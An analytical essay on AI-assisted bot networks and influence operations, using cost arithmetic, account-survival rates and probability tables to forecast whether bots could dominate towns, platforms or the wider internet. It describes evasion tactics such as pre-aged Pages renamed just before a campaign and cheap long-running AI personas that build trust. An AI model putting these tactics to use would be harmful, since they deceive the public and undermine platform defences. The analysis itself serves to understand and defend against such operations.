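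Fraud operations are bigger than political ones. Before and during a joint operation with police and other companies in May 2026, Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, Pages and Groups for fraud and scams. The commenting network that it traced to Israel had 1,263. Size is only indirect evidence of profit, but criminals would be unlikely to maintain so many accounts if the accounts didn't make money. Fraudsters also learn within days whether a message works from how much money it brings in, so AI should be easier to tune for fraud than for politics. Cheaper AI lowers costs for both and probably leaves fraud ahead. Fraud's lead does little to restrain governments, which pay for propaganda out of taxes, and it doesn't protect the platforms, because scam bots take up attention too.

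### If reach is the slowest step

Most of this disagreement is about which step in a campaign is slowest. Suppose a network can write 200,000 posts a day and feeds show 2,000 of them to real people. If writing becomes a hundred times cheaper, the operator can afford 20 million posts, but people still see 2,000, or maybe fewer if the extra posts attract the platform's attention.

The same holds for budgets. Let *s* be the share of a campaign's money that goes on content, and suppose content becomes *k* times cheaper. If everything else costs the same, the operator can afford a campaign this many times as large:

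growth = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, which describes how little a machine gains when only one part of it gets faster. The table shows the result when content becomes a hundred times cheaper.

| Share of budget spent on content | Growth in the campaign |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9.2 times |
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 5% | 1.05 times |

A troll farm that spent nearly everything on writers' wages would have gained enormously from LLMs. A campaign that now spends 95% of its money on accounts, adverts and contractors would grow by about 5%, and free text would hardly improve on that. (A network with cheap accounts and no adverts is different. It spends a larger share of its money on text, so cheaper text would let it grow, though it still wouldn't bring in readers.)

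The argument is sound if AI improves only the writing, but agents might also learn to reach more people. Views and replies are much easier to count than changed minds, so if training works best where software can check the result, agents should get better at attracting attention sooner than at persuading people. The AI-written comments in Meta's Israeli case were an early attempt to reach more people, though nobody has shown how much they contributed to the network's large following.

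Bot networks might also build trust by waiting. *IO Factory* describes a shift from occasional bursts of propaganda to systems that act continuously over time. Human operators can already do some of this. The Russian network aimed at Hungary created some of its Pages months in advance, posted legitimate news on them, and then renamed them all at once just before the campaign. Paying staff to make small talk for a year would cost far more, whereas a year of conversation from one AI persona costs about $4, at a cent a day.

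The benefit of waiting depends on how many accounts survive. If a platform finds 5% of a network's remaining accounts each month, 54% will be left after a year, compared with only 7% if it finds 20% a month. The Hungarian case also shows the tactic's weakness, because changing many accounts' names on the same day is a sign that they aren't real local newspapers.

So the reply is partly right. Better agents could ease the tightest bottleneck for a particular operator, especially where few rivals are trying the same thing. They can't ease it for every operator, because all the patient, charming personas would be competing for the same people's limited free time. Elapsed time is also a limit, because even a flawless agent that joined a knitting forum today would have no year-old friendships there before December 2027.

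### A town, a platform, the whole internet

The known networks tend to have about 1,000 working accounts. What such a network can do depends mainly on the size of the place it enters.

| Real people in the community | Share of all accounts held by 1,000 bots |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.001% |

The network would have to double in size nearly 17 times to match 100 million people account for account. That would take about five years if networks grew as fast as the task lengths METR measures, but there is no sign that they are. The number of accounts doesn't fully determine a network's reach, because one well-placed comment can reach many people.

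The probabilities below are judgements, not the output of a survey or statistical model, and someone else with the same evidence could reasonably halve or double most of the small ones. All of them concern accounts run by software, so a platform full of people posting AI-written text would not count as a takeover.

| Event | By December 2027 | By December 2029 | By December 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
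| Surge: for at least a week, bots raise people's estimate of support for one side by 10 percentage points or more, on one topic or in one small community | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| Platform: for six months, people on an established service with over 100 million users spend more than half their time there on bots' content | 1% | 7% | 25% |
| Ecosystem: the same is true across most large platforms, and people have no widely used alternative | under 1% | 1% | 5% |

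A surge needs a few hundred accounts that survive for some weeks, enough local knowledge to sound right, threads where early comments are easy to see, and nobody who exposes the bots in time. An operator could meet these conditions within a year, with people supplying any local knowledge the model lacked. Some governments have already begun using AI in online networks. Schroeder and colleagues cite a report on a pro-government network in Rwanda that used AI on X, and they think the most immediate risk in African conflicts may come from domestic governments and their challengers. The 80% would be higher if the event only required bots to write most of the posts. But it also requires people's estimates of local opinion to move by 10 points, which is less certain because many residents of a small town know their neighbours' views from talking to them. Such a surge could easily happen without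 being counted, since few towns poll residents before and after a local dispute.

To dominate a large platform, bots would need very many accounts that last, feeds that recommend their posts, users who stay despite the bots, and an owner who can't or won't intervene. Only the first looks achievable within a year, and even then the platform might delete the accounts all at once, as Meta did with the idle accounts from Pakistan. Within three years, better agents might keep large numbers of accounts running, and proof of personhood may still be patchy. The most likely route would then be thousands of unconnected operators, each trying to make money, on a platform whose owner profits from the activity. A small or new site could be overrun much sooner, as Digg was within weeks. Over ten years, the owner's choices matter more than the attackers' skill. A company that filled its feed with its own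 AI characters would meet the test without any hostile network, and that possibility accounts for a good part of the 25%.

Dominating the whole ecosystem would require these conditions to hold on several platforms at once. Private groups, broadcasters and services with identity checks would also have to fail as alternatives, and governments would have to leave things as they were. None of this looks achievable in one year. Three years might be enough for the technology, but hardly for every alternative to collapse. Over ten years, the risks to different platforms are linked, because an agent that could defeat one platform's checks could probably defeat the others', and the same weak incentives affect them all. The chance of losing four large platforms, if each had a 25% chance of falling, would therefore be higher than the 0.4% that independent risks would imply. The chance of losing the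 whole ecosystem is lower than the chance of losing those platforms, because people would also need to have nowhere else to go.

Forecasts from Schroeder and colleagues and from Scott Alexander are broadly consistent with a slow start. Meta calls the defenders' current advantage "real, but likely not indefinite", which is compatible with a takeover at almost any date.

Some countries with small online populations, such as Mali, could lose their online public debate to bots long before the world as a whole does. Schroeder and colleagues also see low internet use in Africa as a chance to put safeguards in place before more people come online. If governments and platforms don't act in time, the people who join over the next ten years may arrive on networks where bots have already been active for years.
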